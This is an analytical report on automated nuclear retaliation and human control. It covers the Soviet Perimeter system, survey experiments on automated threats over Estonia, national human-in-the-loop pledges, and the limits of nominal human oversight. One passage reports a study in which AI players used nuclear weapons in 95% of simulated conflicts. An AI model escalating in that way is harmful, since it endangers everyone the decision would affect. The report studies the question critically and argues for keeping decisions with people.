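The Soviet reason for Perimeter was different, and in some ways more attractive. A leader who receives an uncertain warning must either fire at once or risk losing the ability to fire. If retaliation will follow even after the leader's death, it is much less dangerous to wait and see whether the warning is real. If it is false, no explosions occur and nothing launches.

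*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses this argument to explain why Moscow did not tell Washington about Perimeter, even though a secret doomsday machine cannot deter an adversary. According to former Soviet officers, the system was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to "use or lose" their weapons, not to change the calculations of American leaders.

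Lowther and McGiffin take a similar view of Perimeter and write that an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose. But Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions on home soil, whereas the system they describe would respond to incoming weapons before they landed. This would be launch on warning with the president's decision made in advance. It would spare the president from having to decide within minutes, but it would not give anyone more time to check whether the alarm was real.

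A machine that waited for explosions would give leaders that time. It would also have to work after the explosions, with whatever weapons and communication links were left, so its value would depend less on how fast the enemy's missiles flew. The arguments from speed and patience therefore support different machines. Patience may not require automation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on nuclear command argues that reliable command and control reduces dependence on hair-trigger alerts. A leader who trusts the links and successors to survive can also wait.

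### A threat that nobody can take back

A nuclear threat may not be credible even when the leader who made it is alive and every command link works. Carrying it out against another nuclear power would provoke a devastating counterattack, so the target may expect the leader to decide against it.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped the theory of nuclear bargaining, looked for ways around this problem. One example was the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study, retell his story of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can believably threaten to jump. But if one moves towards the edge, the risk of a fatal slip rises for both, and the other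 may give in to end the danger. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

Leaders can take such risks by staking their reputation on a public threat, putting missiles on high alert or giving launch authority to officers, but in each case somebody still has to choose to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation comes closer to giving up that choice, because a computer takes the consequences of a launch into account only if someone has programmed it to. In the published version they quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

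In 1960, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined an extreme form of automated retaliation. His Doomsday Machine was a computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. If the United States were attacked, the machine would set them off automatically, and nobody could stop it. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn wanted to dramatise the orthodox view of nuclear war as instant and unstoppable, which he thought was absurd.

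Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable, according to a Hudson Institute summary of his book. The Doomsday Machine meets most of these criteria but fails on control. He granted that it would maximise the chance that deterrence worked. But in a passage that Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* reproduces, he called it "totally unsatisfactory" because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". A machine that fired only a few missiles would do less damage but would be no more controllable.

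A simple inequality shows what automation adds to a threat. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear strike if the target crosses the line, and *q* the chance of one if it doesn't, for instance by accident. Let *G* be what the target would gain by crossing and *L* what a strike would cost it. A target that compares the two risks will hold back if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*.

Automation is supposed to raise *p*, but how much that helps depends on how high *p* already is. If an attacker would lose fifty times as much from a nuclear strike on it as it hoped to gain by attacking, a gap of just over 2 percentage points between *p* and *q* is enough to deter it. In the earlier invented example, retaliation followed 72.2% of real attacks with a human in the loop and 96.2% with a human on the loop. Either rate is far higher than needed to deter this attacker. More certainty matters mainly when the attacker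 thinks it can push the lower rate close to zero by killing the leaders or cutting their communications, or when a living leader would be very unlikely to carry out the threat.

A machine that sometimes fires by mistake also raises *q*, which cancels part of the gain, because a target has less reason to show restraint if it expects to be hit whatever it does.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain to test whether people respond to automated threats as the theory predicts. Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

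The experimenters then varied who would carry out the threat. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it, and Putin had announced that Russia's AI systems would launch by themselves if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated group also read that the agencies had confirmed the system was switched on.

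Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They also rated their support for British participation in NATO strikes that would cross it.

Study 1 involved 800 British citizens in September 2023. The automated threat raised the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points, and the share of people who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version. To the experimenters' surprise, automation didn't significantly increase how threatening people found Russia or their support for higher military spending, perhaps because both were already high after any nuclear threat.

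In February 2024, the experimenters recruited about 1,060 citizens for Study 2 and removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more credible. Willingness to back down was also higher under the automated threat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Study 3, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they did not find the automated threat more believable, and put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions.

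| | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross the line | Perceived risk of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 800 citizens | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower; strong opposition 20% against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Higher | Lower, but not significantly | Higher |
| Study 3: 117 MPs | About 39% either way | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

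According to the earlier version of the paper, participants in the first study first read a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear use. After reading it, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. A leader can therefore get a good deal of coercive effect by making the threat explicit, without building an automated system.

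The answers also don't quite fit the steering wheel example. In Study 1, the perceived chance of a strike if NATO crossed the line rose by 12.3 points, and the perceived chance of a mistaken strike if it stayed back rose by more than 13. If both answers are read as probabilities, they rose by about the same amount, so crossing the line became no riskier compared with holding back, yet people opposed it more. They may have wanted to get out of a crisis in which a computer could start a nuclear war, which is closer to the example of the climbers. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves suggest that fear of an accident could make a target back down.

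The MPs' response is harder to explain, since they saw no significant change in either risk. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs' best guesses were the same, but that they felt less sure of them with a computer involved and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that voters would more readily accept an unprecedented automated threat as a reason for backing down. The study tested neither explanation. The nine-point effect comes from only 117 MPs and deserves some caution until someone replicates it.

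### From coercion to retaliation

These results support Lowther and McGiffin less than they seem to. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguished deterring a direct attack from using strategic threats to prevent other serious provocations. Lowther and McGiffin want the first of these, to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. In the experiment, Russia has started a war and threatens a nuclear strike to keep others from helping the victim, and conventional weapons are enough to trigger the strike.

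The difference affects how much credibility automation could add. A threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is hard to believe because carrying it out might destroy Russia, so a machine that removes second thoughts has a lot of room to make the threat more believable. A threat to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons is already much easier to believe. The remaining doubt is whether anyone would be left to give the order, and the participants did not face that question. Schwartz and Horowitz think that automation might also strengthen long-term deterrence, but they leave this to future research. They firmly reject treating their results as a reason to adopt such systems.

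The automated version also included an additional public statement by Putin and the news that the system was on, so automation was not the only difference between the two versions. Public statements can make a threat more credible by themselves, because a leader who backs down after making one looks weak. Some of the 12.3 points may therefore come from Putin's seeming more determined, not from the computer. The result still has some value, since a real leader who automated a threat would probably announce it too.

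The intelligence confirmation is a more serious limitation because participants knew that the machine existed and was on, whereas a real government would have to work that out for itself.

### Proving that the machine exists

In Schelling's game of chicken, a driver shows that he can't swerve by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, where the other driver can see it. A state that hands retaliation to software has no comparably visible way to show that it has done so. Horowitz and colleagues compare such a state to a driver who tears out the wheel but can't throw it out of the window. He can no longer swerve, but the other driver doesn't know that.

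A public test would show that a system has an automatic mode, but not that the mode is switched on. Outside observers can also find a test hard to interpret, as American intelligence did with the Soviet relay test of 1984. Publishing the code would be more convincing, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think this highly unlikely because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, expects that verifying a ban on certain uses of AI in nuclear systems would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Proving that a system is automatic would be similarly difficult. The documents that Danwatch collected, for example, did not settle how Russia's bunker is set.

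If an automated threat works better, a leader has an incentive to bluff by claiming to have one while avoiding the danger of actually having it. Other governments know this, and they also know that leaders dislike giving up control, so they have reason to doubt any such claim. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined than elected ones to hand over important decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz think that an autocrat known to distrust his army might be more believable, since a machine would spare him from relying on his officers. Both could be right, because such a ruler might prefer a machine to his generals but still prefer to make the decision himself.

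New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* cites Perimeter as a counterexample to the idea that no leader would accept automatic nuclear use. The example is imperfect because the evidence suggests that the Soviet leadership normally kept a crew of officers in a bunker between the sensors and the rockets, and it may not have been willing to let a machine launch without them.

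Schwartz and Horowitz answer that a target doesn't have to be certain the machine is real, and may back down if it sees a reasonable chance that it is. This is plausible, but the effect would presumably shrink as doubt grew. If it shrank in proportion, a target that gave the claim one chance in four would raise its estimate of nuclear use by about 3 points instead of 12.3. Leaders could make the claim more believable by staking their reputations on it, and a leader caught bluffing would be less likely to be believed the next time. Intelligence services might also confirm the claim from intercepts or human sources.

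A convincing claim also carries risks. Lowther and McGiffin expect an American switch to automatic mode to encourage restraint. But Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West understand deterrence differently and that AI is likely to worsen the resulting misreadings. A rival that learns during a crisis that Washington has switched its missiles to automatic might see the move as preparation for war.

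### How a veto weakens the threat

If a leader can veto an automated launch, the target may expect the leader to do so, because carrying out the threat would be just as ruinous as it was before automation. The threat is then only as believable as the leader's willingness to let the launch proceed.

The experiments provide slight evidence that the possibility of an override weakens the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz cut the sentence about the computer's final decision from Study 2 because a real system might well have an override. Without that sentence, the effect on backing down was no longer statistically significant. But a significant result in one study and an insignificant one in another don't prove that the effects differ, and the new wording allowed for an override but didn't mention one.

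A veto weakens the threat of retaliation after a decapitation strike much less than it weakens a coercive threat, because the leaders who could use it would be dead or out of contact and the launch would go ahead. The Perimeter design that Soviet planners rejected would have worked this way. A state that only wants assured retaliation can therefore keep a veto, while a state that wants to frighten others into giving way has a reason to remove it, or at least to deny having one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the Dead Hand to illustrate how a commitment that is hard to reverse may bring a short-term advantage and then uncontrolled escalation. Whether a supervisor could use a veto well in the time available is a separate problem.

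### Retaliation without a machine

The main reply to Lowther and McGiffin is that the United States can already retaliate after a surprise attack, and can make that ability more certain by cheaper and safer means than automation. O'Brien (2019) made this argument in *Whither Skynet?* within a month of their first article.

O'Brien began by pointing out that a glide vehicle is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. They may not know where it will land, but they will probably know how many are coming. Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that Lowther and McGiffin also list, can threaten ports and coastal cities but can hardly reach an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast have been a real danger to Washington for decades. Putin has presented the new weapons as a way to get past American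 missile defences. O'Brien does not deal directly with the six-minute hypersonic cruise missile, but a ballistic missile from a submarine close to the coast could already leave only a few minutes' warning.

O'Brien's larger point is that some American submarines are always at sea, where an attack on their bases cannot reach them. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 article in what is now Air & Space Forces Magazine, says a deterrent depends on "what we would have left" rather than on what a country has. If submarines can fire hours or days later, retaliation doesn't have to start within six minutes. To ensure someone can give the order, O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, duplicate communications, and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight so that the president can stay airborne longer. The United States could also copy Britain's letters of last resort, which don't need a working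 communications link.

Lowther was not persuaded, because he worried less about the submarines than about the communications links to them. American planners distinguish the full peacetime network, the "thick line", from the reduced one meant to survive an attack, the "thin line". Lowther feared that cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses and hard-to-detect missiles could break both before the president gave an order, and that the current modernisation plan would not fix this.

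That is a good reason to spend money on links but a weaker one to automate the decision, because an automated system needs sensors to detect the attack and links to send the order, and an enemy would attack those too. O'Brien doubts that software would cope well as its data feeds failed one after another. An automated system could act before the links failed, but it would then be launching on warning again, with no explosion to confirm the attack.

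Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, reached a similar conclusion in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He said that taking people out of the decision "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit" for the United States, which has planned extensively for a decapitation strike against it and trusts its forces to follow a president's order. In his view, Russia automated because it trusted its people less, and an automated system might be preferable for Russia.

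The reply depends on submarines staying hidden, and McGuire is far from sure they will. He thinks better sensors, with AI to pick out faint signals, may make it unwise to count on hiding such large vessels even within the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official in the same conversation, does not think this is close, but he says even a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

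However, detectable submarines would add little to the case for a dead hand, because automation protects the order to retaliate but not the weapons. If an enemy could destroy the submarines and silos at once, a system that waited for explosions would have little left to fire. Only a system that launched on warning would help, and it would have to identify every warning correctly.

### States with less secure forces

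Some nuclear states lack redundant communications or submarines that can stay hidden. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to states that doubt their ability to retaliate, and least to states like the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a state losing a conventional war might automate because it fears an imminent decapitation strike, or might gamble that an automated threat will rescue its position.

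The case for automation is strongest for such a state. If a single strike could kill its leader and cut every link to its forces, an adversary might believe that no retaliation would follow. But states with weak forces often have poor warning systems. Even the Soviet Union could not count on two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. A smaller state will probably have less warning data, so the states with the most reason to build a dead hand may have the worst information to run it with.

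States can protect their ability to retaliate without automating it. Mobile launchers are harder to destroy than silos, and a state that cannot afford submarines may be able to afford trucks and tunnels. It can also name a successor with a separate command post, or give officers conditional launch authority in advance. Such predelegation risks unauthorised use, and a ruler who fears a coup may oppose it, but it leaves the decision with a person who can look at the evidence and wait. If a state does automate, a system triggered by nuclear explosions on its territory is less likely to act on a false alarm than one triggered by radar.

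A state's rivals also influence whether it automates retaliation, because its fear of decapitation comes partly from what they say and do. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest way for nuclear states to avoid the temptation to automate. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants the major nuclear powers to move away from plans that require prompt retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin mention a more direct remedy, reporting that once Washington knew about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal to Moscow that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership.

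## The official position: a human in the loop

Apart from North Korea, no nuclear-armed state has published a policy resembling Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. Seven governments have instead promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Their statements differ on which steps between a warning of attack and a missile launch a person must control. Some would arguably permit a launch that goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

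### Informing, deciding and executing

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France made one of the broadest commitments. In a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's collection of national statements.

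The two verbs determine most of the commitment's scope. "Informing" covers the steps before a decision, such as assessing the warning data and drafting the options. "Executing" covers the steps after it, from transmitting the order to the launch. A promise of human control over only "the decision" would leave out both sets of steps.

Suppose software analysed satellite data, concluded that an attack was under way and recommended a strike in response, without any officer checking its work. If a president approved the strike, a government that had promised human control over the decision alone would have kept its promise. The three-power wording would rule this out if the software's assessment counted as "critical". It seems clear that it should, but each government can judge that for itself. The wording also allows AI to be used at any step, since a person can work alongside the software.

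The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's formal statement of nuclear policy, used nearly the same wording. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Including the end of nuclear use matters because a machine that kept firing after a president ordered a halt could be as dangerous as one that fired too early.

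The Trump administration repeated the promise in its May 2026 report to that year's NPT review conference, but left out the words "all actions critical to". The United States would retain a human in the loop, "in all cases", "for informing and executing the President's decisions". Removing "critical" extends the promise to even minor steps, but without "all actions", one person somewhere in the process might be enough. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence. The administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025 (Saalman, 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*), so there is little else to show what it meant.

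In June 2022 Britain had also promised on its own that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The word "political" indicates that the government must have control, not only the officers at the controls. France's report to the 2026 conference refers back to the three-power paper.

### Section 1638

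Congress adopted a narrower formula in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in the "execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

This is the clearest of the texts on execution because it requires a positive action, and a person who watches a countdown and does nothing has not taken one. But the quoted principle does not cover informing the president, so it would not stop software from assessing an attack by itself.

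The section also covers only AI. A lawyer could argue that it does not apply to a dead hand built from sensors, relays and a timer, because such a system contains no AI. The three-power paper does not have this gap, because its promise of human control applies whatever the technology.

### Control over the decision

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step. China's earlier statements on military AI had not specified which weapons they meant, so the explicit reference to nuclear weapons was new. But the statement doesn't mention the steps that inform or execute the decision, and Saalman finds that China's idea of "human control" remains unclear.

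India made a similar statement in February 2026, when its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" might cover alert levels or deployment as well as use. Until then India had said little in public about AI and nuclear weapons, and Saalman describes its envoys as unwilling to discuss the subject.

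An older Indian document, a 2003 government release on nuclear doctrine, is more precise about who decides. It described a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, as "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". Authorising requires a person to act, so silence would not count as authorisation. The release also mentioned alternative chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities", but did not describe them.

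Pakistan supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. It also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI, as did the United States, Britain and France. China and India did not. The blueprint repeats the words "informing and executing" from the three-power paper.

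### Russia and China

Russia reported to the 2026 conference that it gives people's involvement and judgement a "decisive role" where nuclear weapons are concerned, with strict oversight by the top military and political leadership. This wording comes from an unofficial machine translation, so individual words may be imprecise. But Russia does not identify any particular step that a person must carry out. A leader who activated an automatic system in a crisis could be described as having played the decisive role.

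The statement is therefore compatible with every version of Perimeter described earlier, including the rejected design with a stop order. Russia also resists more exact language. In December 2024 it objected to using "meaningful human control", Pakistan's preferred phrase, in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it.

China's most recent formal text, an arms control white paper from November 2025, provides that humans should take "the ultimate responsibility" for military AI and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". It does not apply this promise specifically to nuclear weapons. Saalman treats this as a return to China's broader wording from before the Biden–Xi statement. China did not repeat its 2024 commitment in the white paper, but that does not mean it has withdrawn it.

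The phrase about "relevant" systems comes from a paper that China submitted at the United Nations in 2021. The paper also said that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The power to suspend a machine that is already running is a veto. For a nuclear missile, "at any time" could only mean any time before launch.

### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, which makes a public promise about how it would control them unlikely. North Korea's 2022 law includes a clause on automatic strikes, which seems at odds with a pledge of human control.

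### Would a veto be enough?

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that the United States affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Under that rule, a supervisor's failure to object would not count as authorisation. Later pledges mostly use the vaguer word "control".

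For nuclear weapons, "control" has to describe something people do before launch, because nobody can supervise a ballistic missile in flight and steer or stop it all the way to its target. Stopping a countdown might qualify. In 2023, an advisory board to the US State Department urged the government not to accept "human control" as the standard for autonomous weapons, partly because the phrase implies supervision up to the point of impact.

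If a leader watches an automated launch sequence run, could stop it and chooses not to, her government could plausibly claim that she controlled the decision. If she is dead, or the link to her has failed, the government has to base that claim on her earlier choice to switch the system on. Lowther and McGiffin defend their design in much this way, arguing that the president has chosen every response beforehand. A promise to keep a human in the loop for "the decision" might allow that defence, but the defence is much harder to make if the promise also covers execution, because a machine would be carrying out the president's choice.

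The table gives a reading of each text on this point. No government has published an official answer.

| Text | What people must control | Would a supervisor with only a veto satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute a decision | Probably not; "involvement" suggests taking part |
| US posture review, 2022, and US report, 2026 | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | No, on the usual meaning of "in the loop" |
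| Section 1638 | Execution, where AI is used | No; silence is not a positive action |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | The weapons, "at all times" | Arguably, while a political leader can use the veto |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Arguably |
| Indian statement, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Arguably, though the 2003 release points the other way |
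| Pakistani statement and the *Blueprint* | Decisions on use, with the actions that inform and execute them | Probably not |
| Russian report, 2026 | No particular step | Probably |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | "Relevant weapons systems" | Probably |

The "arguably" in India's row matters because of the country's position on conventional weapons. In a 2025 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, India equated full autonomy with a human out of the loop, and it wanted any new framework to exempt weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. The paper was not about nuclear command, but India evidently regards a supervisor with a veto as providing some human control.

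### Which promises bind

None of these statements is a treaty. A posture review sets out one administration's policy, which the next can replace, and the same is true of Britain's AI strategy and China's white paper. The three-power paper and the *Blueprint* are political commitments, so a state that abandoned them would face diplomatic consequences but would not breach a treaty.

A public promise can occasionally bind a state by itself, if the state intended to take on a legal obligation. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The British and American promises about what they "will" do come closest to meeting this standard, but they appear in policy documents. Biden and Xi affirmed only a "need", which is weaker still. It would be difficult to persuade a court that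 any of these governments meant to give up the right to change its policy.

Section 1638 is different because it is part of a statute, which neither the current president nor a later one can repeal. But it declares a policy about what AI use "should not" compromise, which is weaker than a prohibition, and the policy statement itself carries no penalty.

A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in 2023 would have set a firmer rule by specifically prohibiting officials from using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under meaningful human control. The bill did not become law, and such a ban would raise constitutional questions about the president's powers as commander-in-chief.

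### The case for AI in support roles

Nearly everyone who wants more AI in the nuclear enterprise wants it to help people, not replace them. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said the decades-old command network badly needed an upgrade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He said AI would improve decision-making, but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Hays argues in the study for the Federation of American Scientists that new hardware and software will not be enough, and that the United States should use AI to make the network more resilient while keeping meaningful human control.

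Software's main attraction is that it could sort the warning data faster and leave the president more of the 15 to 30 minutes to think. In the first section's invented figures, a person in the loop decided in time in 80% of cases, and retaliation followed 72.2% of real attacks. If better software raised the chance of deciding in time to 90%, retaliation would follow 81.2% of real attacks, and mistaken launches would rise from 3.8% to 4.3% of false alarms. That increase in retaliation is more than a third of the increase from moving the human on to the loop, while the increase in mistaken launches is about a fiftieth as large.

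The gain shrinks if the software makes the person's judgement worse. If a confident but wrong assessment cut the chance of recognising a false alarm from 95% to 85%, mistaken launches would rise to 12.8%. A person in the loop would still be a better safeguard than the supervisor in that example, but would lose much of the advantage.

Some Chinese scholars have been hopeful too. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information when nuclear states distrust one another. In 2022, a scholar at Dalian Maritime University suggested that AI could make early warning more reliable and help verify arms control agreements. But the Tsinghua report also warned that the same reconnaissance would help an enemy find mobile missile launchers. One state's better reconnaissance may therefore leave another less sure that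 its own missiles would survive an attack.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, proposes a more ambitious role for AI models, which would predict how an adversary's leaders might respond to an American strike. Planners would supply profiles of the leaders, their presumed aims, the forces on both sides and how much each side had at stake.

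In his example, the United States is considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several, and people would still choose the targets and the course of action.

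Peters argues that if AI can predict such responses better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That may be right, but it is very hard to test whether AI does predict them better. Forecasters can check a weather model against thousands of days of weather, but no war has shown how China responds to an attack on Hainan, so a figure of 10% could be badly wrong without anyone finding out in time. Tests on past conventional crises would help somewhat, though the most important cases have no precedent.

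Peters mentions a study from King's College London in which AI players used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. He takes this as a reason to keep the decision with people. The result is also a reason for caution about the forecasts, since a model that tends to escalate might predict that others will too.

His proposal would fit every pledge about "the decision". It would also fit the "informing" pledges, but only if officers examined the forecasts rather than simply passing them on.

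### How far integration has gone

Accounts from 2026 seem to disagree on this. Scharre and Depp, two American defence analysts, wrote in June that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. Work on nuclear uses continued, however, and they give NC3 cybersecurity as an example.

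By contrast, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, says AI is already being integrated into nuclear weapons systems without the safeguards to manage it. The initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, wants every nuclear-armed state to review its systems for ways AI could make them fail.

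The two accounts can both be true, because "nuclear systems" covers much more than the launch decision. Saalman surveyed official documents along with technical, media and industry reports. In the United States, she found signs of AI in diagnostics for NC3 equipment, B-52 bomber maintenance and warhead stockpile management. The agency that builds American warheads has a strategy for using machine learning to design, manufacture and inspect them. In India, the signs were mostly in missile production. In China, they included missile guidance, radars and other early-warning platforms.

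Of these, the Chinese early-warning systems come closest to the decision, because their errors could make an attack seem real. But Saalman's survey relies heavily on indirect sources, and a trade report that a radar uses AI doesn't establish what the AI does or whether an officer checks its output. The United States already uses older, semi-automated technology at this step to detect and track possible launches (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

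Cotton's testimony to the Senate in March 2025 suggests that American plans go further than current practice. He asked for data scientists with AI expertise and saw opportunities to bring machine learning into the "nuclear systems architecture". He also repeated the posture review's promise of a human in the loop almost word for word, so he evidently saw no conflict between that promise and these plans.

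### Talks in autumn 2026

As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February, and the NPT review conference had ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for agreement than most other nuclear issues.

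After a summit in Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was due to meet by November.

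In the week of 5 October, officials from the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises held unpublicised talks in New York on their doctrines and forces. Diplomats disclosed the meeting to the Arms Control Association, which reported it in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In April, France, which chairs the group, had proposed an agenda that included reducing strategic risks, a halt to producing fissile material and the treaty banning nuclear tests. None of the five governments has published an outcome.

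Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt found no timetable or arms-control commitments (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

A day later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would be a major operation.

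"Involved" is a loose word, since a supervisor with a veto is involved in some sense. Bessent also said that AI should not be "autonomous" in major military actions, which is stricter if the word covers supervised weapons, as it does in the Pentagon's directive. But this is one official's spoken summary, and Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained, as of late November, how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

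## The view that a human in the loop is not enough

Critics of the human-in-the-loop pledges agree that a person should authorise any nuclear launch, but doubt that this gives much protection. By the time a decision reaches the president, software may have selected the evidence, drafted the options and used up most of the warning time. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) calls the pledges "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states can also keep the probability of an accidental launch below a set limit.

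### How a person can approve a launch without controlling it

If one program misreads the sensor data and others build on its result, officers may then brief the president from a summary that omits any doubt about the first reading. Saltini and Pan worry about such errors, which can spread unnoticed through a complex system whether or not a person is in the loop.

Software can also limit the president's control by drafting the options. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that leaders with little time could receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. A president who picks from the menu may never consider an option the software left out, such as waiting an hour.

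Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes both problems worse. Su and colleagues describe a gradual form of it, in which operators come to mistake the machine's suggestions for their own judgement. An officer in that position would honestly report having made the decision. Saltini and Pan add that an operator who distrusts the system may instead hesitate over a correct warning.

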